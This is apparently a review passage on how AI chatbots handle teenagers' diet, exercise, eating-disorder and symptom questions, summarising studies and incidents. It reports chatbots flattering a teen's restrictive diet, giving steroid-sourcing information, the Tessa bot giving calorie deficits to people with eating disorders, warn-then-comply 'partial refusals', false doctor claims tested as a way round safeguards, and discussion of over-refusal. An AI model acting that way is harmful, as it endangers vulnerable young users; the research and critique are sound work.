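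In February 2026, *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* tested more recent models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) on diet plans for phenylketonuria. People with this inherited condition can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, but need a small, exact amount of it each day. Of 48 one-day plans for invented patients, some of them adolescents, 36 contained less phenylalanine than prescribed. The chatbots' own nutrient figures were not consistently too high or too low, but the errors varied a lot between plans. Dietitians who didn't know which model had written a plan gave higher ratings when the prompt contained detailed clinical information.

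That pattern fits how a language model works. Without tools, it estimates the calories in a bowl of lentil soup from the text it was trained on. A current model that looks up each food in a nutrient database and adds the values with code should come much closer to its target. But if a 15-year-old shouldn't be dieting, an accurate 1,400 kcal menu is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, because following it will give her the full planned deficit.

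AI does better on the parts of meal planning that don't need exact quantities. *Domain-Dependent Performance of Human Experts and AI Systems in Pediatric Menu Evaluation* (2026) compared how AI systems and several groups of people judged children's menus. The AI was more accurate than at least some of the human groups on variety and on how processed the food was, but less dependable on precise amounts. This suggests using an AI coach for tasks that don't require a calorie count, such as suggesting ten breakfasts, turning leftovers into lunch or writing a shopping list for a family on a tight budget.

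Many adults already get good results from this sort of help. When the New York Times asked readers about using chatbots for nutrition, more than 500 replied and their stories were overwhelmingly positive, according to The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), though people who reply to such a request are not a typical sample. Trials offer firmer support. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 trials in which chatbots brought small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. According to the review, the effect on weight was unclear in an earlier set of studies because they had small samples and short follow-up.

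### Load, rest and injury

An exercise programme can hurt someone even when each session in it is reasonable, often because it is too big a change from what the body is used to. Coaches sometimes estimate training load by multiplying the minutes of a session by how hard it felt out of 10. A girl who jogs for 30 minutes three times a week at an effort of 4 has a weekly load of 360. Five 45-minute runs a week at an effort of 6 would raise it to 1,350, almost four times as much. Her fitness may improve enough within weeks, but bones and tendons adapt more slowly.

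*More details, less variability?*, a study of the training programmes ChatGPT writes, cites research linking excessive or abrupt increases in exercise to muscle and bone injuries in children, and to children giving up exercise. It also cites research showing higher injury rates among athletes whose programmes lacked proper progression.

Progression is a weak point in AI programmes too. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* (2026), a review, describes 12-week weight-training programmes by GPT-4 that broadly followed professional guidelines on training frequency, weight and repetitions but lacked specific rules for when to add weight and how to adjust to the person. In another test covering conditions such as high blood pressure and obesity, GPT-4 dealt with the main safety points but did not take account of medicines or of how someone tolerated the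 exercise. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one may handle medicines well if the user lists them. It still needs the user or a wearable device to report how the last session went.

Any programme an AI coach suggests therefore needs to account for the exercise a teenager already does. A girl who asks for three runs a week may also have football practice on Thursdays, a match on Saturday and two PE lessons. A programme that looks gentle on its own can leave her without a day off. Sports doctors generally advise young athletes to take at least one a week.

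Adult exercise programmes overlook the risk to a teenager's growth plates, areas of cartilage near the ends of the long bones that are weaker than the bone around them. General soreness in both legs that fades within a couple of days is usually harmless. Pain in one spot that gets worse with running, causes a limp or wakes a teenager at night may be an injury to a growth plate or a stress fracture, a small crack from repeated loading. The AI coach should tell a teenager with this kind of pain to stop running and see a doctor or physiotherapist, because offering stretches for "shin pain" could keep them training on a cracked bone.

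An AI coach can explain to any healthy teenager how to do a squat, but before writing a 12-week programme, it should ask about the teenager's health, medicines and any reason to avoid certain exercises. *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (2026) treats all three as essential to an exercise prescription.

Most teenagers would be healthier with more exercise, and *The AI recommendation paradox* notes that many people have little access to qualified trainers or physiotherapists. An AI coach that sent every beginner to a specialist would probably keep some of them from exercising.

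### Training on too little food

Food and exercise plans are most dangerous when a teenager follows strict versions of both. Sports scientists measure the problem by calculating energy availability, which is the energy from food minus the energy used in exercise, divided by fat-free body weight.

A 16-year-old runner might weigh 55 kg, of which 43 kg is not fat. If she eats 1,500 kcal a day and uses 400 in training, she has 1,100 kcal left, or about 26 for each of those 43 kilograms. In adults, scientists commonly treat less than 30 as low and around 45 as enough. To reach 45, she would have to eat about 2,340 kcal a day. These thresholds come largely from short experiments on young women, so they are a rough guide for a teenager, who also needs energy to grow.

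Someone who read the food plan and the running plan separately would not see this. An AI coach that helps with one should ask about the other, even if the two requests came in different chats. Constant tiredness, feeling cold, frequent colds and slower times despite harder training are early signs, but they are easy to mistake for laziness or a bad week. A missed period is a clearer warning, but boys have no equivalent sign.

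For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used xAI's chatbot, Grok, between November 2025 and January 2026 through accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. One tester described a highly restrictive diet combined with intense, high-volume exercise. Grok responded with praise and an estimate of the calories burned, and did not identify the combination as unhealthy or as a possible sign of an eating disorder.

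Here the user brought the plan, and Grok wrongly approved it. A sycophantic model easily praises someone who reports hard work towards a goal. The calorie estimate may have done more harm than the praise, because it lets the user treat each run as permission to eat less or a way to cancel out dinner. The example shows that this failure occurred, but the assessment does not give the age on the account used or how often Grok answered this way. It also describes Grok only as it behaved in January 2026.

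### Supplements and sports claims

Many teenagers ask AI about supplements, but diet and sport are poor subjects for a model that learns from the internet. Jeukendrup points out in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that both fields are full of commercial claims and pseudoscience. He helped audit chatbots' answers to health questions, including questions in both fields.

For that audit, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field graded the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary reader who followed it without professional guidance to an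 ineffective treatment or to harm.

Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did worst on nutrition (z-score +4.35), next worst on athletic performance (+3.74) and best on vaccines (−2.57). The audit's z-scores measure how far each field departs from an even spread of problems. Tiller told the New York Times that 72% of the 50 nutrition answers would be ineffective or harmful if someone followed them, The Star reports.

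Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A question like "Which supplements are best for overall health?" invites a list of products, although most healthy people who eat a varied diet need few or none. Requests for meal plans and training programmes are also open-ended.

The 72% figure does not measure how often today's chatbots are wrong about food. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested in February 2025. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from 2022 and was already old when tested. Tiller expects newer versions to do better. Some questions also carried little physical risk, such as whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon. The audit's ranking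 of the fields will probably last longer than its percentages, because weak evidence and heavy marketing are still common in diet and sport.

The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, and one was to a question about anabolic steroids. Grok, by contrast, gave Common Sense Media's testers information on obtaining steroids. Steroids can permanently stop a teenager's growth by closing the growth plates early. A coach should explain such harms frankly to a boy who asks, refuse to help him buy or dose steroids, and suggest a doctor he can talk to if he has already started.

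An AI coach should answer questions about legal supplements without recommending a brand or a dose. Protein powder is mostly an expensive form of food, and a teenager who eats enough rarely needs it. The evidence for creatine is good in adults who lift weights, but there are far fewer studies in teenagers. Pre-workout powders are a bigger worry because some contain at least 200 mg of caffeine per scoop. European food-safety guidance suggests that young people have no more than 3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 165 mg for someone weighing 55 kg. Products sold as fat burners may contain stimulants that the label doesn't list. The coach can also ask what the user hopes the product will do, because a user who is always tired may need more food, more sleep or a blood test for iron.

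A coach shouldn't talk a teenager out of supplements they need, such as vitamin B12 for vegans who don't get it from fortified food. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), researchers collected 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets from five chatbots. The answers were broadly useful, but every chatbot gave some potentially harmful content. The researchers concluded that the main issue is whether a chatbot can detect when an ordinary food question has become one about clinical safety.

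### What nobody has measured in teenagers

Bilen and colleagues' study examined 60 meal plans that chatbots wrote, but nobody followed them, so it doesn't show how the plans would affect anyone's health. Adults also wrote the prompts, and Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that this makes it hard to know how chatbots respond to teenagers' own questions. The young people she works with often combine a chatbot's output with other sources, so they may not follow a plan exactly. A teenager who ignores the portion sizes could eat enough, while one who skips the snacks could eat even less than the plan recommends.

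No study has followed teenagers on AI diets, and research on adults fills only some of that gap. The Star describes a patient who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months to relieve stomach trouble, and developed fatigue, hair loss and worrying weight loss. A growing teenager could plausibly fare worse. Bilen and colleagues cite a review that found only five studies of chatbots for adolescents' nutrition and exercise. The young people mostly used and accepted the chatbots, but the studies produced few results on health.

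Texas Tech University's *Comparison Between the Health Effects of an AI-driven Model* is a registered trial that compares ChatGPT alone, a dietitian alone and the two together as treatments for obesity. It could show what happens when people follow the plans. The evidence on teenagers is even thinner for exercise than for diet. There seems to be no study in which a qualified coach checks AI exercise programmes written for 15-year-olds, which would be the counterpart to Bilen and colleagues' study.

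One study, *ChatGPT-Delivered Physical Activity Intervention for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, did involve real children, supervised by their parents. A researcher gave the parents three 40-minute training sessions on prompting ChatGPT, the parts of an exercise session and supporting their child. The parents then asked ChatGPT for a four-week home programme and ran it themselves. This is very different from a teenager alone with a phone, so the study can't show that an unsupervised programme is safe, but it does offer a practical model for families who want to use ChatGPT for exercise programmes.

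### A procedure for a safer answer

The steps below apply to any user who is or may be under 18. They are based on the failures described above, but no trial has tested them together.

1. **Question the goal.** Before using a height or weight, the coach should ask what the user wants to change and why now. A boy who is tired of being last in PE may need a running programme more than a diet. A girl whose coach told her to get lighter may need help answering the coach. One or two questions at a time are enough, and they should soon cover sport, illness, medicines and what the user eats at present.

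2. **Leave out calorie targets.** The same applies to target weights, daily deficits and calories burned. It also applies to menus with every portion in grams, which are a calorie target in another form. Stephanie Partridge, who studies nutrition at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that teenagers shouldn't restrict calories "unless it's in a supervised way with health professionals." The coach can suggest regular meals with a starchy food, a source of protein and vegetables, water in place of sugary drinks, and extra food on training days. For exercise, it should start from the user's current week, raise one thing at a time and keep a rest day.

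3. **State what is unknown.** A general line about consulting a doctor is easy to skip. "I don't know how fast you're growing or whether you take any medicines" tells the user what is missing and lets her supply some of it. The Star describes a 39-year-old man who followed a chatbot's high-fat diet for weeks before remembering that his doctor had told him to limit animal protein because of kidney stones. The chatbot dropped the diet once he mentioned this, but had not asked beforehand. Numbers need the same openness. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* (2026) advises users to check whether a nutrient value comes from a label or database or whether the model inferred it, and whether the serving size matches what they will eat.

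4. **Name the stop signs.** The coach should give the relevant ones with the plan, because a teenager who feels ill on day four may not come back to ask.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Fainting, or chest pain during exercise | Stop and get an adult at once; see a doctor before exercising again |
| Dizziness, or days of feeling cold and exhausted | Eat, pause the training, tell a parent and see a nurse or doctor |
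| Periods that stop or become irregular | See a doctor, even if training is going well |
| Pain in one spot on a bone, or a limp | Stop running and jumping; see a doctor or physiotherapist |
| Hiding food, vomiting, or fear of eating | Drop the plan and tell a trusted adult or doctor |

5. **Involve an adult.** The coach should suggest someone who can help with this particular plan. A PE teacher can judge whether the training is too much, a school nurse can check growth, and whoever cooks can make sure there is enough dinner. If the pressure to lose weight comes from home, the adult should be someone outside it. The coach can make the step easier by writing a short version of the plan to show them.

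For the 89 kg boy in Bilen and colleagues' prompt, a flat refusal would also be a poor answer. Obesity at 15 raises the risk of type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, and he may have a good medical reason to lose weight. A first reply could read:

"I can help you eat well and get fitter. I won't set a calorie number, because you're still growing and I can't tell from your height and weight how much you need. A doctor or school nurse can check whether losing weight would be good for you, and I can help you write to them. For now, I suggest eating three proper meals a day, keeping rice, bread or potatoes on the plate, and swapping sugary drinks for water. If you feel faint or start skipping meals, it's important to stop and tell an adult. What made you want to start now, and do you play any sport? If you tell me who cooks at home, I can write some dinner ideas for them too."

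If he replies that a dietitian has given him a daily target, the coach can build menus around it, look up each food in a nutrient database and give him the totals to take to his next appointment.

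## Diet requests from someone with an eating disorder

In March 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told its helpline volunteers that it would close the service and rely more on a chatbot called Tessa. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had developed an eating disorder in childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details it gave her a rate of weight loss, a daily calorie limit and a daily energy deficit. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May.

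The psychologist Alexis Conason told the chatbot Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, but it still recommended calorie counting and a "safe daily calorie deficit", according to Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss*.

Tessa's designers had tried to rule out such answers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, told reporters that the version they built and studied could only choose from prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative model that could write new ones. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it and it would not have agreed. The team's research was about a different version of Tessa from the one Maxwell used.

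Prewritten text can also go wrong. In October 2022 another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa was urging users to swap "unhealthy" snacks for "healthy" ones. WYSU reports that Cass blamed the prewritten script and that Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it.

### Why ordinary diet advice can do harm

Eating disorders are mental illnesses. People with anorexia restrict food and fear gaining weight. People with bulimia binge and then try to undo the binge, while those with binge eating disorder binge but don't try to undo it. Many people with these illnesses are not thin. In anorexia, a calorie deficit that a doctor might recommend to someone else is part of the illness. In bulimia and binge eating disorder, strict dieting often causes the hunger that sets off the next binge.

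*From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) reports interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about how generative AI could affect people with eating disorders. Several said that these patients tend to think in black and white, which can turn a general tip into a rule. An average person may read "limit snacks" as a suggestion, but a person with anorexia may never eat a snack again. One psychologist said that a doughnut may be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one available to someone with anorexia. Patients also tend to lower their goal weight as they approach it, so an AI coach that helps a user reach one target may soon be helping them pursue a more dangerous one.

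Warnings do little to make diet advice safer for someone with an eating disorder. Gilmour and Toseeb (2026) note in *We can’t stop teens asking AI about body image* that young people with rigid or perfectionist thinking may follow a chatbot's list exactly and ignore the caveats at the end.

The advice is also risky for people whose weight seems to justify it. Someone can restrict food severely and be seriously ill without being thin, and praise for losing weight then hides the illness. Maxwell, also one of the 15 interviewees, said such advice helped keep her undiagnosed for 19 years and that she almost died.

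### Why users hide the disorder or ask for permission

People with eating disorders often feel ashamed, or want to keep the disorder and fear that someone will interfere. Others don't think they are ill. A user may therefore tell an AI coach only that they want to "eat clean", or that the question is for a friend. A question about the warning signs of an eating disorder may come from a worried parent or from a teenager who wants to hide them.

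A chatbot appeals to young people with eating disorders partly because its replies don't show alarm. Gilmour, a clinical psychologist, posed as a 14-year-old girl who wanted to lose a great deal of weight in two weeks, and the chatbot's first reply was warm and included a yellow heart. Gilmour and Toseeb see some value in the calm replies, because a girl can ask something she can't yet say aloud, and putting the worry into words may help.

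Some users ask permission to eat a food, as in "Can I eat butter?" The clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) regard this as a form of reassurance seeking that can keep an eating disorder going. A "yes" relieves the anxiety for one meal, but the user may then need to ask about the next. Listing butter's calories and fat content is worse, because it gives the user new reasons to worry.

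Clinicians often respond to the feeling behind a patient's question about diet. One psychologist told Winecoff and Klyman that if a patient asks why she needs so many calories, a clinician might tell her she sounds unsure how to nourish herself, and ask what nourishment means to her. Arguing about the number would draw them both into the disordered reasoning of the illness.

### Seven kinds of risk

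From the interviews, Winecoff and Klyman drew up seven kinds of risk:

1. **General diet and health advice**, such as calorie estimates or a "healthy" weight, given to someone for whom it is unsafe.
2. **Encouragement of disordered behaviour**, such as dangerous ways to lose weight.
3. **Help with hiding symptoms** from family or doctors.
4. **Thinspiration**, meaning images or text that make extreme thinness or strict dieting look desirable.
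5. **Reinforcement of negative beliefs and comparisons**, for example by agreeing with a user who calls herself a failure, or by rating her looks.
6. **Too much attention to the body**, as in a relaxation exercise that dwells on the stomach or thighs.
7. **Narrow views of who gets eating disorders**, such as the idea that only thin, white girls do.

A filter can look for explicit requests to hide symptoms, but many sentences on the list would be harmless to most readers. Safety tests have often missed these sentences. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the original MLCommons AI Safety benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, excluded dieting advice and negative body image from its eating disorder category.

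Even praise can be harmful. Fitzsimmons-Craft, another interviewee, described an early rule-based chatbot that asked users what they appreciated about themselves and praised every reply, including when some users named a visible sign of being underweight. Her team found the problem only because clinicians were reading the conversations.

Stricter filtering can also do harm. When social media platforms removed posts about eating disorders, they also removed posts that helped people recover. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Winecoff and Klyman at first recruited these experts through their own contacts, and they did not measure how often chatbots cause any of the seven problems. The list is therefore most useful as a guide to what developers should test.

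### Good and bad advice in the same conversation

Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 or 15. Two were curious about weight, two were curious about dieting, two were upset by a comment about their weight, and two disliked their appearance. The other two had signs of an eating disorder. Doctors had told them they were underweight, but they wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret. Two people with experience of eating disorders helped finalise the scripts. The researchers ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant, for 20 conversations in total.

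In every conversation, the chatbots suggested talking to a trusted adult or a professional. When a child with signs of an eating disorder rejected that idea, they explained how to have a constructive talk with parents or doctors. They also discouraged crash diets, but the same conversations could include tips for reducing hunger. Some children who asked about popular diets received a list of commercial ones even after giving their age.

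Children who asked about their appearance mostly heard that bodies differ and that they shouldn't compare themselves with others, while those who asked about weight or dieting got advice about managing weight, often presented as advice about health. A girl who is unhappy with her body could ask either question, so the kind of help she gets may depend on how she words it.

The chatbots neither asked for more context nor named a regulated service such as the NHS. Sheen and colleagues propose replies that change as the user reveals more. Once a user says she wants to lose weight secretly, for example, the coach would stop giving food and exercise advice and direct her to support. The conversations date from December 2023 and January 2024, and newer models have since replaced both chatbots, so the proposal is now more useful than the findings about the chatbots' behaviour.

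### Changing the user's story and the request

Pucci and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on what the user reveals. Each of their 11,712 prompts combined a context, meaning what the user says about herself, with a request. Either part could be ordinary or risky. A risky context mentioned an eating disorder or made a claim that might get around safeguards, such as that the user was a doctor. Risky requests included menus with far too few calories and questions about eating things that aren't food.

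The researchers gave every prompt to three small open models from 2024: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A clinician specialising in eating disorders then rated 268 of the answers. The table shows the share judged unsafe. Each percentage is based on 21 to 23 answers.

| Context | Request | Example | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Wants to eat well and asks what to eat today | 4% | 30% | 30% |
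| Ordinary | Risky | Wants to "eat clean" and asks for a very low-calorie menu | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky | Ordinary | Has anorexia and asks about eating butter | 91% | 0% | 43% |
| Risky | Risky | Asks for a very low-calorie menu for a friend with bulimia | 68% | 0% | 39% |

The 68.2% figure that Pucci and colleagues highlight is Qwen's result when both parts were risky, not an average for risky contexts. Gemma gave no unsafe answers in those contexts.

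Gemma's safety depended heavily on users disclosing their risks. Across the full set of prompts, it completely refused 94% of ordinary requests that came with a risky context, but only 2% of risky requests that came with an ordinary context. A girl who asked for a very low-calorie menu without mentioning her anorexia would lose most of the protection. Many people with eating disorders hide them, so a safeguard that relies on users disclosing the illness will miss many of those who need it.

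Refusals also varied with the illness named. Llama completely refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa" but 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. The evidence that falsely claiming to be a doctor affected refusals is weaker. Qwen refused only 6% of prompts with that claim, compared with 52% of prompts without a false claim. But the supposed doctors seem to have asked only for menus and food recommendations, and Qwen refused less than 4% of such requests overall, so the claim itself may have made no difference.

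Some answers were partial refusals, in which the model warns the user or declines, then gives the advice anyway. For example, it may say that it can't provide a meal plan for someone with bulimia and recommend a specialist, then write "However" and give a full menu. The warning makes the answer seem careful, but the user still has a menu to follow. "Fake Friend" found the same pattern in ChatGPT.

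Partial refusals made up 10 of the 268 rated answers and 0.24% of all answers. The rate is low partly because the software that sorted the answers counted advice with an ordinary caution, such as "check with your doctor", as no refusal. A user may see little difference between such advice and a partial refusal.

Qwen was probably unsafe less often across the full set than in the sample the clinician rated. It refused none of the sample's 22 prompts in which both parts were risky, but it refused 70% of such prompts in the full set. The clinician judged every complete refusal in the sample safe. If that held for the rest, at most 30% of Qwen's answers to such prompts could have been unsafe. The full set isn't a natural mix of questions either, since more than four-fifths of its prompts were requests for permission to eat something.

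These rates don't describe today's leading chatbots. The models were small, and the researchers ran them without the hidden instructions and filters that companies add to their products. They also cut off each answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which could have removed a referral at the end. No prompt gave the user's age, and the only clinician who rated the answers was a co-author. It is still worth testing whether current products also depend on users disclosing their illness, because even a more capable model can't detect an illness that the user hides.

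Pucci and colleagues also counted "food noise". The term refers to intrusive thoughts about food, and they extend it to language that might provoke those thoughts. About 9% of the words in answers to ordinary requests matched their word lists. But the lists include "broccoli", "fresh" and "sliced", so almost any useful answer about dinner would match, which makes the count a poor measure of harm.

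### What clinicians report and what companies do

Clinicians were still warning about chatbots in late 2026. In September, Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026) passed on psychologists' concerns that children were using them as a "secret eating disorder coach". The center sells treatment, so it has a financial interest in parents' concern, but its staff also see cases that tests with invented users can't capture. In December, NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reported that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. Such reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show what share of users it affects.

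OpenAI's usage policies prohibit promoting eating disorders (OpenAI, 2025). For users under 18, it guides the model to take extra care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A request for secrecy is a useful clue, because a teenager with an ordinary interest in food has little reason to make one. OpenAI's new alerts about eating disorders go only to parents with linked accounts, as Bonifacic reports.

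Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that scan a conversation for particular dangers. According to Anthropic, one looks for signs of suicide and self-harm so that Claude can direct the user to support. In its account of Claude's safeguards, Anthropic says classifiers can also change how Claude interprets a message before it replies. The same method could work for disordered eating, but it would need different examples, because someone who asks for a lighter dinner may never mention self-harm.

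In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots had become much better at responding to suicidal thoughts but consistently missed warning signs of other conditions common among teenagers, including eating disorders. Companies have since changed their products. To find out whether chatbots now detect eating disorders better, researchers would need to test them with users who don't disclose the illness.

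### The case for continuing the conversation

Refusing every request about food would have prevented the unsafe answers in Pucci and colleagues' study. But the clinicians they consulted warned that only pointing to an official factsheet may not help an isolated person who wants someone to understand her. They suggested that a model might slow the conversation with a reflective question, such as whether the user is sure she wants to know. The model would also have to distinguish ordinary sadness from something more serious, such as staying at home as a punishment for eating.

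Chatbots built for treatment show some promise. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at raised risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among those who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial didn't include teenagers or test how a general chatbot responds to diet requests.

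Patients may also trust these systems too much. Winecoff and Klyman describe a 10-day field study of a chatbot for managing eating disorders. Users valued being able to talk without judgment. The chatbot sometimes encouraged dieting or a focus on weight, but users reported high trust in it, which may have made them less critical of such replies. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that validation, which helps with some problems, too often makes eating disorders worse.

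### A reply to one ambiguous request

Suppose a 16-year-old asks, "Am I allowed pasta tonight? I already had a sandwich at lunch." She may have heard a myth about carbohydrates from a teammate or started making strict rules for herself. A good first reply works in both cases.

| Line of the reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Pasta is a normal dinner, and eating lunch doesn't mean you should eat less tonight." | It answers her, since she might take a refusal as a "no". It leaves out calories and portion sizes. |
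| "You don't need my permission to eat." | It avoids making the coach the judge of each meal. |
| "What made you wonder about it?" | It invites her to say more without suggesting that she is ill. |
| "If food or your body is worrying you, a school nurse or doctor can help, and I can help you write to them." | It names people who can help and makes the first step easier. |
| "If you just want dinner ideas, tell me what's in the kitchen." | It gives a user without a disorder what she came for. |

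If she replies that a teammate told her not to eat carbohydrates more than once a day, the coach can correct the myth and suggest a sauce. If she says she is trying to make up for eating lunch, or that her parents mustn't find out, the coach should stop giving diet and exercise advice. It should ask whether she has fainted, has chest pain or has hardly eaten for days, any of which calls for medical care the same day. Someone who has eaten almost nothing for days shouldn't suddenly eat large meals without medical help, because this can dangerously disturb the salts in the blood. If none of these applies, the coach can still help her tell an adult she trusts and find an eating disorder service or helpline in her country.

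A user with an eating disorder may say that a dietitian has approved a very low calorie target. The coach can't verify this, and people sometimes invent such approval. It can write menus for a professional's plan that provides enough food, but if the target is very low, it should refer the user back to the dietitian and not write a menu in the meantime.

She may also accept the first answer, then ask about rice the next evening and bread the evening after. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they suggest she can't eat without checking. Another "yes" would only help her eat one more dinner, so the coach should gently mention the pattern and encourage her to talk to someone about it.

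## Questions about symptoms, medicines and drugs

Suppose a 15-year-old boy writes to a chatbot, "My chest is tight after football and my inhaler isn't really helping." A safe answer to a medical question goes through five steps, and this one may have to stop at the first:

1. Check for danger signs, which doctors call red flags.
2. Ask for the missing facts that could change the answer.
3. Judge how soon the person needs care.
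4. Give only the advice that is safe without an examination.
5. Say when to seek care, and from whom.

An inhaler that isn't relieving an asthma attack is a danger sign. The AI coach should tell the boy to get the nearest adult, call an ambulance and keep using the inhaler as his asthma plan directs. Questions about pollen or his fitness can wait. If he had asked about a runny nose, the coach could have gone through all five steps.

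Researchers have tested chatbots on each of these steps, but mostly with adult patients or adult users.

### Danger signs

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 30 medical scenarios about adults (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses.

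In an extra test, ChatGPT Health sent patients with textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta to the emergency department in all 128 responses. But when a 36-year-old man had used his inhaler four times without relief, it sent him there in only 4 of 32 responses. In one explanation, it identified his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then played this down because he could still speak in full sentences.

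Reassuring test results sometimes made the answers worse. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood tests, which can't show whether someone is suicidal. A normal smartwatch pulse reading in a teenager's message might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. In November 2025, Common Sense Media similarly found that chatbots often offered medical explanations for signs of a psychiatric emergency.

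Teenagers' ordinary complaints can also be signs of something dangerous. Type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood or adolescence with thirst, frequent urination and weight loss, and a girl on a diet may welcome the weight loss. A boy with a painful testicle may write "stomach ache" out of embarrassment, but a twisted testicle needs surgery within hours. An AI coach therefore has to ask specifically about signs such as thirst and testicular pain.

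### Where the conversation loses facts

A language model can have extensive medical knowledge and still be little help to the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a randomised controlled trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

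The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Comparing the two sets of results shows where the information was lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% with every model |

The first problem was that some participants left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found such omissions in the participant's first message in 16 of them. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model had asked.

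The second loss occurred when the models replied to participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Some participants had asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

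The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people who used a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, with roughly 43% choosing correctly. All three models are now old, and current ones are probably better at getting the relevant facts from users. The participants also weren't ill, so they had to describe symptoms they had only read about. Real patients can feel their symptoms, but may also be frightened or in pain.

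A teenager may also leave things out because she doesn't want to type that she could be pregnant or took a friend's tablets, especially if a parent sometimes checks her phone. The coach can make it easier to answer by explaining why it asks: "Could you be pregnant? I ask because it changes how quickly you'd need to be seen." To reduce the second loss, it should give one clear recommendation before any list of possible conditions.

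### How urgent is it?

Ramaswamy and colleagues had three doctors decide how urgent each case was. For 30 of the 60 cases they agreed on a single correct level, and ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes:

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
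| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

Some reports have mistaken the study's accuracy figures for error rates. *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) describes the system as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but those are the shares it got right. The study's abstract makes this mistake easy because it gives the same two numbers straight after mentioning "failures". *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the correct error rates. The system over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases (83 of 128 responses) and under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64), so neither rate applies to all 960 responses.

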